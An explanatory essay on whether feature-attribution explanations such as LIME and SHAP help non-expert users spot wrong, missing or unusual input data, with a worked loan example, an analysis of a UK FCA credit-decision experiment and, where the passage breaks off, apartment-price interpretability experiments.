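# Whether feature-attribution explanations help non-expert users find problems in a model's inputs

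## What a feature attribution shows, and what can be wrong with an input

A feature attribution is an explanation of a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in information about a case, divided into items called features, and returns a number called the prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will repay, the price a flat will fetch or the probability that a patient has influenza. Its developers fit it to past cases with known outcomes, called the training data, rather than writing its rule by hand. The attribution gives each feature a number, positive if the feature raised this prediction and negative if it lowered it. Software commonly draws these numbers as a bar chart. For a photograph or a passage of text, it highlights the pixels or words instead, and the result is usually called a saliency map.

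The people who see feature attributions are rarely the ones who build models. A loan officer, benefits caseworker, doctor or applicant usually has no training in machine learning, though any of them may know the case far better than the developer does. The hope is that if these non-expert users can see which features counted, they may notice when something has gone wrong. But a prediction can be wrong because the model's rule is bad or because a good rule was given bad information, and a display that exposes one fault need not expose the other. How far attributions could help with bad information depends first on what they compute, which can be worked out by arithmetic before anyone runs an experiment.

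### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method queries the model without examining its internals. It generates many altered copies of the case being explained, runs the model on each copy, and weights each by its similarity to the original. It then fits a simple linear model with only a few features to these weighted results. The linear model would approximate the full model poorly across all cases, but the two should roughly agree near this one, and the linear model's weights serve as the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has influenza. LIME lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, and a doctor can then judge whether to trust the prediction.

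SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the method that Lundberg and Lee set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It rests on an idea from the mathematics of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how players who earn a sum together should divide it, given that what a player adds may depend on who has already joined. His solution lets the players join one at a time, credits each with the amount by which the total grows on arrival, and averages over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP the features are the players. Before anyone reveals a feature, the best available guess is the model's average prediction. Revealing the features one by one moves that guess, step by step, to the actual prediction, and a feature's attribution is the average size of its step. In symbols, the attribution of feature j is

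φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the prediction to expect if one knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j.

SHAP values always sum to the difference between a given prediction and the average prediction. LIME doesn't guarantee this, and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that the two methods explain different quantities. If the prediction is a driver's chance of crashing, Shapley values account for the difference between that chance and the average for everyone with a licence, while LIME accounts for the difference from the average for similar drivers.

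For one sort of model the Shapley sum collapses into something one can do on paper. Suppose the model is linear, which means that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose also that the features are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to another. Then, as Aas and colleagues prove,

attribution = weight × (recorded value − average value)

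and the starting point is the average prediction. The reason is short. Revealing a feature replaces its average with its recorded value and leaves every other term of the sum alone. The step therefore has the same size whichever features came earlier, and averaging over the orders changes nothing.

### Recorded values, true values and five kinds of input problem

The formula above has "recorded value" where the published one has only the feature's value, because the value a system has recorded for a person can differ from the true one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, build this difference into their definitions. The decision that the evidence warrants compares a threshold with the true probability of the outcome, given the person's true values. The actual decision compares the same threshold with the model's estimate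 of that probability, given the recorded values. A decision can therefore be wrong because of the estimate or because of the recorded values, and correcting one does not correct the other.

An input problem is a fault in the values, or in the choice of what to collect. It comes in at least five kinds.

A wrong value is a recorded value that differs from the true one. Freiesleben and colleagues trace such errors in lending to how data is entered, transferred and collected. For example, an applicant may have changed jobs since the last update, a credit history may list the same entry twice, or a court record may belong to someone else with the same name.

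Most models cannot run with arbitrary gaps in their input, so someone must first replace missing values with numbers, which is called imputation. A common choice is the feature's average over all cases. The filled-in value then looks like any other number.

An unusual value can be a problem even when it is correct, because the training data contained few cases like it, or few with this combination of values. The model still returns a prediction that looks as definite as any other.

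An omitted fact is one that bears on the outcome but is not recorded in any of the features. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for further information that would reverse the decision if it were taken into account. Their example is a student suspected of cheating who can produce early drafts, handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. The case against her may follow correctly from the recorded features and still be unsound once the drafts are considered.

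A biased value comes from a process that errs in one direction for a whole group of people. If managers rate one group of employees too low, the ratings in a personnel file can be misleading even if every one was copied correctly.

These kinds of problem overlap. A biased value is in a sense a wrong one, and so is an average that stands in for a missing income. The kinds differ mainly in what a person must know to notice them. Noticing a wrong value requires knowing a fact about one individual, while noticing a biased value requires a comparison across many people, which no single file contains.

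### Errors in the decision logic

All five differ from a decision-logic error, which is a fault in how the model uses correct information. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe a medical case from Caruana and colleagues (2015). A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because asthmatic patients had received the quickest treatment and so died less often. The hospital's records may all have been accurate, but the rule was dangerous, since a hospital that followed it would have treated asthmatics later.

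Attributions are well suited to errors of this sort. A doctor who sees a bar for asthma pointing towards lower risk can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about the particular patient. Ribeiro and colleagues had such cases in mind. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a faulty rule from its training data, but the post being examined contained exactly what its writer had put there. The paper's human tests also concerned the model, not the record of one case. People without expertise picked the better of two classifiers and improved a poor one by altering its features.

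Suppose the patient in the influenza example did complain of fatigue, but the receptionist forgot to enter it. LIME would list the absence of fatigue as evidence against influenza. This is medically sensible, so a doctor relying on general knowledge would have no reason to object. To catch the mistake, she would have to ask the patient or remember what the patient told her.

### A constructed loan example

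The following lender does not exist, and its numbers are for arithmetic only. It scores applicants by the rule

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 20 × debt collections − 0.4 × card use

with income in thousands of pounds and card use as the percentage of the credit-card limit that the applicant has drawn. A debt collection is an unpaid debt that a creditor has handed to a collection agency. The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. Across all applicants the average income is 40, the average number of collections 0.5 and the average card use 40, so the average score is 50 + 20 − 10 − 16 = 44. Assume that the features are independent, and that the rule itself is exactly right. Whatever goes wrong below is then an input problem.

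| Applicant and file | Income | Collections | Card use | Score | Income bar | Collections bar | Card-use bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true values | 50 | 0 | 30 | 63 | +5 | +10 | +4 |
| A, as recorded | 50 | 1 | 30 | 43 | +5 | −10 | +4 |
| B, true values | 90 | 1 | 30 | 63 | +25 | −10 | +4 |
| B, as recorded | 40 (filled in) | 1 | 30 | 38 | 0 | −10 | +4 |
| C, true values | 60 | 1 | 10 | 56 | +10 | −10 | +12 |
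| C, as recorded | 60 | 1 | 40 | 44 | +10 | −10 | 0 |

Applicant A has never had a debt in collection, but her file wrongly lists someone else's. The error lowers her score from 63 to 43, and the lender turns her down. Attribution is most useful in a case like this. Her chart has two positive bars and one negative bar, and the negative bar is next to the only false entry. If A sees the chart, she knows where to look and can recognize the entry as false. However, the bar shows only −10, half of the 20 points she lost, because it compares her one recorded collection with the average applicant's 0.5 rather than with her true figure of zero.

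Applicant B earns £90,000 and does have one debt in collection. With a complete file he scores 63. His income, however, has dropped out somewhere between two databases, and the system has filled in the average. He now scores 38, a loss of 25 points, which is more than A suffered. His chart gives no hint of it. The income bar has no length at all, and the only negative bar belongs to the debt, which is real. A man in B's position might well conclude that the debt sank his application and leave it there. (Whether people do overlook filled-in values in this way is a question for experiments, and several research groups have run them.)

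The bar is empty because of how SHAP represents a missing feature, which it has to do to compute its steps. The simplest version that Lundberg and Lee describe substitutes the feature's average, so a file with the average already filled in gives the same result as a file without the feature. A zero bar can therefore mean either that an applicant has an average income or that nobody knows what he earns.

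An incorrect value, like a missing one, can have a bar of zero. Applicant C has used 10% of her card limit, but her file has 40%. The mistake lowers her score by 12 points and loses her the loan, yet the card-use bar is zero because 40% is the average.

### What the bar measures and what the error costs

The three cases follow from two formulas. For any one feature of a linear score,

bar = weight × (recorded value − average value)

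effect of the error = weight × (recorded value − true value)

and subtracting the second from the first gives

bar = effect of the error + weight × (true value − average value).

The last term is the bar that a correct file would have produced. So the bar equals the effect of the error only for a person whose true value is average. For everyone else, it combines the effect of the error with the effect of the person's true value, and the chart doesn't separate the two. An applicant who has A's income and card use, but really does have one debt in collection, gets the same chart as A. That applicant's −10 contains no error, while A's −10 is the sum of an error worth −20 and a good record worth +10.

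An input with a positive bar can also contain an error that lowers the applicant's score. If an applicant earns £90,000 but her file lists £60,000, her income bar shows +10 even though the error has lowered her score by 15 points. Anyone who checks the chart for reasons behind a refusal will skip a positive bar, which is reasonable if they want to learn what counted against her.

A reader who knows the true value can do better if the display also shows the recorded value and the average. A's bar is −10 and A's recorded value is half a collection above the average, which implies a weight of −20 per collection. The reader can then work out that removing the false entry would restore 20 points. This method fails for B and C because their recorded values equal the average, so calculating the weight would mean dividing zero by zero.

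Unusual values tend to get longer bars because they lie far from the average. An applicant who has drawn her card to the limit has a card-use bar of −24. But the bar multiplies distance by the feature's weight, which has no bearing on how unusual a value is. The z-score, which does measure unusualness, compares a value's distance from the mean with the usual spread and requires no model. Suppose the lender also counted years at the current address, with an average of 8 and a weight of 0.05. An applicant who had lived in one house for seventy years would be rare but would have a bar of only about 3 points. Unusual combinations are even harder to see, because the linear formula gives each feature its own bar and has none for the combination. Fifteen years with the same employer is unremarkable, and so is an age of 22, but someone should check a file that contains both.

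The formula cannot calculate a value for a fact that the model's inputs omit. Suppose C's wealthy sister has agreed to guarantee the loan, but the application form has no field for guarantors. The chart will have no bar for the guarantee. It will also have no gap to show that something is missing, because the SHAP values for the model's three features add up to exactly the difference between the average score and C's score. The chart can therefore look like a complete account of the case.

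Bias in the input values may also shift the average used to calculate the bars. Suppose creditors send tenants' debts to collectors sooner than homeowners' debts, which adds half a collection to a tenant's file on average, and tenants make up 60% of applicants. This lowers tenants' scores by 10 points on average. But the lender computes its average number of collections from the same files, so that average is 0.3 higher than it would be without the bias. A tenant's collections bar is therefore only 4 points lower, on average, than it would be with unbiased files. The other 6 points come off the average score from which all the bars start, and homeowners' collections bars are 6 points better as a result. The larger the share of applicants a distortion affects, the less of it appears in their bars, and a distortion that affected everyone equally would not appear in the bars at all.

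### Other models and other attribution methods

Most real models are more complex than this one. When features interact, the size of a step depends on the order of the features, and no short formula exists in general. The number of feature sets to consider doubles with each new feature. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features. Beyond that, software estimates the values from a sample.

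Features are also rarely independent, so the expected prediction for a partly known case can be defined in two ways. The marginal version fills in the unknown features from the whole population, and the conditional version fills them in from people who share the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field's mathematics, that the two agree only when features are independent. Aas and colleagues favour the conditional version and warn that ignoring dependence can produce badly wrong explanations even for a linear model. But the conditional version has a drawback for anyone looking for errors. Each feature's bar also reflects what that feature suggests about the others, so a mistake in one recorded value can change the bars of correct values. B's filled-in income might get a bar after all, but its length would reflect his card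 use or his debt rather than his earnings.

The point of comparison is also a choice. Sarpong and Commey list a vector of zeros, the population mean and samples from the training data among the common options. In the loan example, suppose the lender compared applicants with those it had approved, whose average income was 60. A's income bar would switch from +5 to −5, even though the file and the model were the same. Given such choices, we should expect methods to disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

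For tables of numbers, LIME by default sorts each feature's values into four ranges, and the explanation depends only on which range a value falls into, as Garreau and von Luxburg show. For a linear model, its output is still proportional to the model's weights, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise. But suppose one of the ranges ran from £38,000 to £55,000. If an applicant's income of £52,000 were recorded as £40,000, the applicant would lose 6 points, but LIME would return the same explanation for either figure. A much smaller mistake that crossed a boundary could change the explanation completely. Because LIME compares one range with the others, an average income does not generally get a bar of exactly zero, so B's chart would look different, though it would not be more informative about his salary.

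A bar can also lead users to suspect a fault where there is none. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe features that are unrelated to the outcome but still improve the prediction. Suppose a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model adjusts for age, and age gets a bar. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to this disease may suspect the model or the file when neither is wrong. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues doubt that experts can validate a prediction from its attributions as easily as the influenza example suggests. They conclude that popular attribution methods cannot reliably answer questions about models, training data or individual inputs.

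*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proposes a method that can single out a suspicious input, which SHAP and LIME do not do, but it requires the observed outcome. The paper is about unexpected outcomes, not wrong inputs. In one of its examples, a model predicts a building's energy consumption from measurements such as outside temperature and humidity. When the meter reading is quite different from the prediction, the operator wants to know which measurement to blame. Idé and Abe prove that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients (a method that averages the model's slope along a line from a reference case to the actual one) can't help with this, because they give the same attributions for the gap between prediction and meter reading as for the prediction alone. With LIME, this happens because subtracting the meter reading from every prediction shifts only the constant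 term of the fitted line and leaves the weights unchanged. The proposed method instead searches for the small correction to the inputs that would make the observed outcome most likely. A lender deciding on an application does not have the outcome, since nobody will know for years whether the applicant repays.

An attribution alone cannot show whether a recorded value is correct. LIME and SHAP use the model, the recorded values and a set of comparison cases, but not the true values. If two people have identical files, one accurate and one full of mistakes, they receive the same attributions apart from sampling noise, however complex the model is.

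### Using an attribution to direct a check

An attribution can therefore suggest which input to check, but to find an error the user needs to know both the recorded value and the true one. If a chart shows "income: +5" without the recorded income, the applicant can't tell whether the model used £50,000 or some other figure unless she also has the weight and the average. The true value is harder to provide. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that an applicant typically knows only the entries she supplied herself, and may have made mistakes in some of those. The loan officer has the file but doesn't know first-hand whether the applicant incurred a debt listed in it. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people access to their own data and letting them run the model on corrected values. This kind of what-if query shows the effect of an error directly.

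The bars offer some guidance on where to look first. A file with forty entries may be more than anyone will check, and a long bar at least marks a value that strongly affects the score, relative to the average. Checking from the longest bar down works well for A, whose false entry has the longest bar, but B would reach his income last.

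## The UK credit experiment: wrong data against flawed decision logic

In the constructed example, Applicant A's file contained someone else's debt, and the chart showed a long negative bar beside this entry, the only false one. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment that put 8,860 adults in roughly her position. It asked them to judge a lender's decisions on credit-card applications and varied the explanation that came with each decision. One decision rested on wrong data and two on a poor rule, so the results can show whether an explanation that helps people find wrong data also helps them find a poor rule. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published the work in February 2025 as a research note, and such notes may not represent its position. Four of the six authors worked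 at the FCA and two at the University of Warwick.

### Five applications

Every participant judged the same five applications, in random order, and imagined being the applicant in each. They read a profile of the applicant's circumstances, then a message from the lender with the outcome and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers told them to take the profile as true, warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and paid them for each correct answer.

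To determine which answers were correct, the researchers built a decision tree from the FCA's credit-file data. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer. This one predicted whether a borrower would miss a scheduled payment in the next twelve months. It correctly accepted one of the five applicants and correctly refused another. It wrongly refused the other three, and the researchers modelled these mistakes on common failings of machine learning.

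In the wrong-data case, the applicant has had no debt collections in the past two years, but the lender's file lists one. The rest of the file matches that of the applicant the tree rightly accepted, with no late payments, an income of £40,000 and a card balance at 11% of the limit. In the overreliance case, the debt collection is real, but the applicant earns £180,000, has no late payments and also uses 11% of the limit. The tree refuses anyone with a collection, whatever the rest of their file shows. In the ignored-feature case, the applicant earns £280,000 and has no collections. The tree refuses him without checking his income because he has one late payment, has paid off only 2% of his credit and uses 80% of his limit.

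Only the false debt collection is an input problem. It was also the only fault participants could check, by comparing the profile with the file. The two high earners' files are accurate, and the fault is in how the tree uses them. Whether a man who earns £280,000 and has repaid almost nothing is a good risk is a matter of judgement, and some of the people who accepted his refusal may have thought the lender was right.

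### Four explanations

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations, with about 2,200 people in each group. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces all the screens.

The data-centric explanation was a table of six items from the lender's file. For each item, it listed the applicant's recorded value, the average for past applicants and the source, such as a credit reporting agency. It did not show which items had affected the decision, and it appeared below a caution that the algorithm does not always use all six.

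The features-based explanation listed only the items that the tree had used for this applicant. It gave each item's recorded value, a label such as "Most important" or "Very important", and a statement that the item had increased or decreased the likelihood of approval. This is a feature attribution in words rather than numbers. Another group saw the same information with the averages and sources added, which the researchers called the combination. The remaining group saw the combination plus the decision rule, for instance that the lender rejects an application with more than 0.5 debt collections.

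Because the model is a tree, we can work out part of what to expect before seeing the results. Correcting an entry that the tree never used would leave every answer along the branch unchanged, and therefore the outcome too. So an error that changed the decision must involve at least one item in the features-based table, and the problem that Applicants B and C had, a harmful error with an empty bar, cannot arise. But the table also leaves out whatever the tree didn't use. The man with £280,000 sees four rows, none of which shows his income, so he has to get that fact from his profile. The features-based table therefore helps readers who are looking for wrong data but makes it harder for them to notice a neglected fact.

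A SHAP chart would not separate the items as neatly as the explanation the participants saw. For example, a simplified tree might accept only people with no collections and no late payments. If 90% of applicants have no collections and, independently, 90% have no late payments, the average prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For someone with one collection and no late payments, the prediction is 0. The Shapley formula gives the collection −0.855 and the clean payment record +0.045, although the tree rejected this person without using the payment record. The participants' results therefore carry over to SHAP charts only with some caution.

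### What participants accepted and challenged

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the data-centric group, which served as the control. For the other groups, it shows the difference from the control group in percentage points, adjusted for age and sex.

| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination and decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound acceptance: accepted | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
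| Sound refusal: accepted | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data: challenged | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one feature: challenged | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored feature: challenged | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five applications | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Confident to disagree | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

Attribution helped slightly with wrong data. Before adjusting for age and sex, the gain from the features-based table was 2.9 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When planning the experiment, the researchers consulted policy and academic stakeholders and chose 5 points as a meaningful difference, which is more than the gain they found. There was little room for a larger gain, because the data-centric group failed to challenge the wrong data only 7.5% of the time. The features-based table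 reduced those failures by nearly two fifths.

For the two faults in the decision logic, the same table did worse than the plain list of data. The share of participants who challenged the overreliance was six percentage points lower, and the share who challenged the ignored feature was 11 points lower, which left only about 40% of the features-based group objecting to the refusal of the man with £280,000. On its summary page for *Credit where credit is due*, the FCA calls it surprising that an overview of the data exposed faulty logic better than explanations that dealt with the logic directly.

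Adding the decision rule to the combination reduced challenges to every fault. Challenges to wrong data fell from 95% to 93%, to overreliance from 71% to 59%, and to the ignored feature from 36% to 31%. The rule's effect is the easiest in the experiment to isolate, because the two versions differed only in the rule. The rule made no significant difference to judgements of the two sound decisions.

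Belton and colleagues call the data-centric explanation the most effective on average, but that average depends on the mix of faults tested, and two of the three were in the decision logic. Based on the published differences, people would catch more of a lender's mistakes with the features-based table than with the data-centric explanation once wrong data caused about four fifths of those mistakes, assuming the two logic faults were equally common among the rest. A lender with a well-tested model and messy files could be in that position, though the experiment does not show how many lenders are.

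Participants did take in the information in the attribution. When asked which change to the profile would do most to get the application accepted, 85% of the features-based group correctly chose fewer debt collections, compared with 67% of the data-centric group. Yet the features-based group was less likely to object when debt collections had too much influence on the decision.

More of them also said they had enough information, and more said they were confident. The researchers read this as a disconnect between people's view of their own abilities and their performance. But the question asked how confident people would feel to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", and someone could be confident about objecting to a mistake they had found without overestimating how many they find. The answers do show that a lender who chose an explanation by asking customers which one they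 liked would choose the wrong one for exposing faulty logic.

### Whether they challenged for the right reason

A challenge doesn't prove that the participant found the fault. In both the wrong-data case and the overreliance case, the features-based group saw the same one-row table, which showed that one debt collection, labelled "Most important", had decreased the likelihood of approval. Participants could tell whether the collection was real only from the applicant's profile. When it was real, most people still challenged the refusal because the rest of the profile was good. The wrong-data applicant also had a fairly good profile, so some of the 92% may have objected to a harsh decision without noticing that the data was wrong.

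The researchers asked everyone who challenged a decision to pick a reason from a list that included incorrectly entered information, overreliance on one piece of information and failure to consider an important piece. Among those who challenged the wrong data, 69% of the data-centric group and 80% of the features-based group chose incorrect entry. The data-centric group did better on the ignored feature, with 61% picking the right reason compared with 41% of the features-based group.

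These percentages cover only people who had correctly challenged the decision, according to the FCA's data dictionary for *Credit where credit is due*. The explanations affected who challenged, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable. Multiplying each percentage by the unadjusted share who challenged converts it to a share of all participants, including those who did not challenge. The results below are calculated this way from the published figures, and Belton and colleagues do not report them.

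| Challenged and named the right fault | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination and decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 64% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| Overreliance on one feature | 15% | 9% | 11% | 9% |
| Ignored feature | 31% | 16% | 17% | 14% |

On this measure, attribution looks considerably more useful for wrong data. It raises the share who found the fault by about 12 points, compared with 2 or 3 points when only challenges are counted. The difference matters in practice because the lender in the experiment warned that it would reconsider a decision only for a valid reason. An applicant who complains that the lender gave too much weight to a debt she never had may not get her decision reconsidered. The harm for flawed decision logic is also larger on this measure, with the share who found the ignored feature falling by about half.

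The low figures for overreliance mean less than they seem to. About 79% of those who challenged that decision said that the algorithm had failed to consider something important. This is nearly the same complaint, since a tree that uses only one feature ignores the others, and the researchers attribute the low figures to this similarity. More than nine in ten of these challengers blamed the logic for at least one of these two reasons, so few can have blamed the data.

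The reasons listed may also have helped participants find faults. Anyone who challenged a decision saw a list of all three kinds of fault, including data entered incorrectly by the lender, before going on to the next application. Real refusal letters seldom include such a prompt.

### Fewer items, or a rule to check against

Belton and colleagues propose two hypotheses for why the same explanations helped with one fault and hurt with the others. They tested neither and say the experiment was not designed to identify mechanisms.

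One hypothesis is that a simple error is easier to see when there is less to read. In the wrong-data case, the data-centric table had six rows while the others had one. The researchers cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that more information made a model's mistakes harder to detect. They add that the advantage might reverse with a model that uses many features, since an attribution table would then be the longer one.

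The single row differed from the six both in appearing alone and in carrying labels that marked it as the most important item and as a reason for the refusal. Either difference could have drawn people's attention to the false entry. No group saw a six-row table with labels or a one-row table without them, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. If people noticed the false entry because the table was short, a lender could get the benefit by printing a brief extract from the file without importance labels. But to pick the right row, the lender would still have to know which entries the model had used.

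The other hypothesis is that explaining the logic makes people more likely to accept it. Once people know the rule, they may check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is any good. The large drop for overreliance when the rule was shown fits this well. Answers to one comprehension question may also support it. The lender had written that the algorithm did not decide alone and only helped staff find risky applications. Afterwards, 46% of the data-centric group could identify this role, and the figure was 12 points lower among people who saw the rule. They may have thought the rule was the whole decision.

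The hypothesis fits the wrong-data case less well. A participant who applied the rule to her own profile would find that the lender had broken it, because she had no collections and the rule refuses only people with more than 0.5. Checking compliance should therefore have led her to the error, but the rule lowered detection by 2 points. She would miss the error if she applied the rule to the lender's figure of 1, because the refusal would then seem to follow the rule. The experiment did not record which figure people used. The extra text may also have distracted them, as the salience hypothesis would predict.

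Strong hints given only to the data-centric group may explain part of the results on faulty logic. That group's table put the income of £280,000 next to an average of £43,166, which made it easy to notice. The sentence above the table cautioned that the algorithm might not have considered everything, which nearly describes the fault. The other groups saw neither, so their lower scores may not show that attribution discouraged them from thinking for themselves. The hints can't explain the harm done by the decision rule, though, because the two groups compared to measure that harm saw the same table.

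### From the experiment to a refused applicant

Participants needed only to compare two numbers, 0 and 1, to find the wrong data. All four explanations included the recorded value, and the profile gave the true value, which participants were told to believe. The false entry was also in the top row of every table.

Outside an experiment, applicants must supply the correct information from memory or documents, and the lender may not believe them. British Gas acknowledged to one man that he owed it nothing, but told the credit agency Equifax that the entry in his file was correct. It agreed to correct the entry only after Which?, a British consumer organisation, got in touch. The FCA's *Credit Information Market Study* (2026), a consultation that proposes new rules on the accuracy of credit files, reports that the public record sometimes still shows a court judgment for debt as unpaid after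 the debtor has paid, because debtors do not know that they need to inform the court. These debtors know that they have paid, but have no reason to suspect the file. An explanation that displayed the recorded entry could help them a good deal, but the experiment did not test such a case, because its participants had been warned to expect errors and three of the five decisions they saw were wrong.

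The experiment had no group without an explanation. The researchers judged that they would learn little by asking people about a decision without telling them how the lender had reached it. That is reasonable for wrong data, since a participant who cannot see the lender's figure has nothing to compare with her profile. But without such a group, the experiment can only compare one explanation with another. Participants given the data-centric explanation were slightly worse at detecting wrong data than those given two of the others. The FCA wrote in its summary that this explanation "impaired" detection, but it may well have been far better than no explanation. For faulty logic, the profile and the bare refusal might have served people as well as any of the four explanations.

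Each fault also appeared in only one application. With more than 2,000 people in each group, the percentages are precise for these five applicants, but we cannot tell how much they depend on the kind of fault and how much on the particular numbers. Fewer people might have objected to the overreliance if the applicant had earned £60,000 instead of £180,000. Wrong data might have been harder to catch if the file had understated an income by a few thousand pounds, or if the false entry had been one of a dozen that the model used. Belton and colleagues warn that some of their findings may be artefacts of the context and examples they chose.

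### A calculation: how many challenges would be justified

Even very good detection would leave a lender with many unfounded challenges if few refusals rested on wrong data. The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from the research note. Assume that 5% of refusals rest on wrong data and that all the others are sound. Take from the features-based group a detection rate of 94%, and assume that people challenge 5% of sound refusals, which is about the share of that group who did not accept the one sound refusal. (Some of them may have answered that they didn't know.) In general,

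justified share of challenges = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of refusals that rest on wrong data, d the share of those that people challenge and f the share of sound refusals that they challenge. Of 10,000 refusals, 500 would rest on wrong data and 470 of these would draw a challenge. So would 475 of the 9,500 sound ones. About half of all challenges, 470 out of 945, would be justified.

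The 5% for wrong data is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1%, only about 16% of challenges would be justified, and at 10%, about 68% would be. Survey figures on credit files don't establish the right percentage. In a July 2024 survey of 4,193 people, 32% of those who had checked their credit report in the past five years found a mistake, according to Which?'s *Credit reports mistakes widespread*. But only a quarter of the public had checked, some perhaps because they already suspected a problem, and a mistake in a report need not lead to a refusal.

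The 5% challenge rate for sound refusals is probably too low. The applicant the tree rightly refused had four debt collections, an income of £21,117 and a card at 96% of its limit, and few people would expect a lender to accept her. People with borderline files would presumably challenge refusals more often. If they challenged 20% of sound refusals, only one challenge in five would be justified.

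Attribution raises detection from 92% to 94%, which under the same assumptions means 10 more justified challenges for every 10,000 refusals. The number of applicants who also name the right fault rises from about 320 to 380, so 60 more could tell the lender that the entry was false.

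## The apartment-price experiments: unusual inputs and more visible models

In the credit experiment, people who caught the false debt had a profile to compare with the lender's file. Such a comparison doesn't help when an input is correct but so unusual that the model predicts badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people handle such cases better when they can see how the model works. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in all, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They expected visibility to help, but in three of the four experiments people handled the unusual cases worse when they could see the model's workings. Belton and colleagues later drew on this result for their hypothesis about short tables.

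### Same predictions, different screens

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City. Eight features described each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most participants also had the help of a linear model. In one version it used only two features:

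price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The other version of the model used all eight features. The researchers kept the three numbers above fixed and fitted weights for the remaining six features. Each version explained 82% of the variation in prices. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction and the number of features the model used. Combining the two versions with the two displays gave four groups, and the first two experiments also had a fifth group with no model.

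Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever version they had. The researchers also picked apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, with one exception described below. Any difference in behavior between the groups therefore had to come from how the model looked on the screen.

A linear model with visible weights is a favourable case for explanation because users can calculate its predictions directly from the weights and inputs. When users do badly with LIME or estimated SHAP values, the cause may be an inaccurate explanation of the model. That can't be the cause when they do badly with visible weights.

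The display was not a feature attribution, however, because the weights stay the same for every apartment.

### Ordinary apartments

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each, and then worked through twelve new ones without learning the prices. For each new apartment, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten new apartments were ordinary, and the table shows average errors and distances for those ten.

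| | Two features, weights visible | Eight features, weights visible | Two features, weights hidden | Eight features, weights hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Distance between own estimate and prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Distance between own estimate and sale price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

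People who saw two weights were much better than the rest at predicting the model's output. People who saw eight did worse than everyone else, including those who saw none. But understanding the model better did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had expected the group with two visible weights to stay closer to the model's predictions than the group with eight hidden weights, but they found no significant difference.

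The model's average error on these ten apartments, calculated from the published tables, was about $180,000, so participants would have done better by copying its predictions than by adjusting them.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments were included to test whether participants would notice a bad prediction. From the model's weight of $350,000 per bathroom, the researchers saw that it would overprice a small apartment with too many bathrooms. Their data contained one such apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature version predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature version $1.10 million, which is the exception mentioned above.

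They invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature sum is 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000, or $1,516,000, and both versions came to $1.5 million after rounding. An invented apartment has no sale price, so the exact error can't be known, but $1.5 million looks far too high compared with real apartments of about the same size. Besides the one that sold for $649,000, the data included a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet that sold for $1.17 million.

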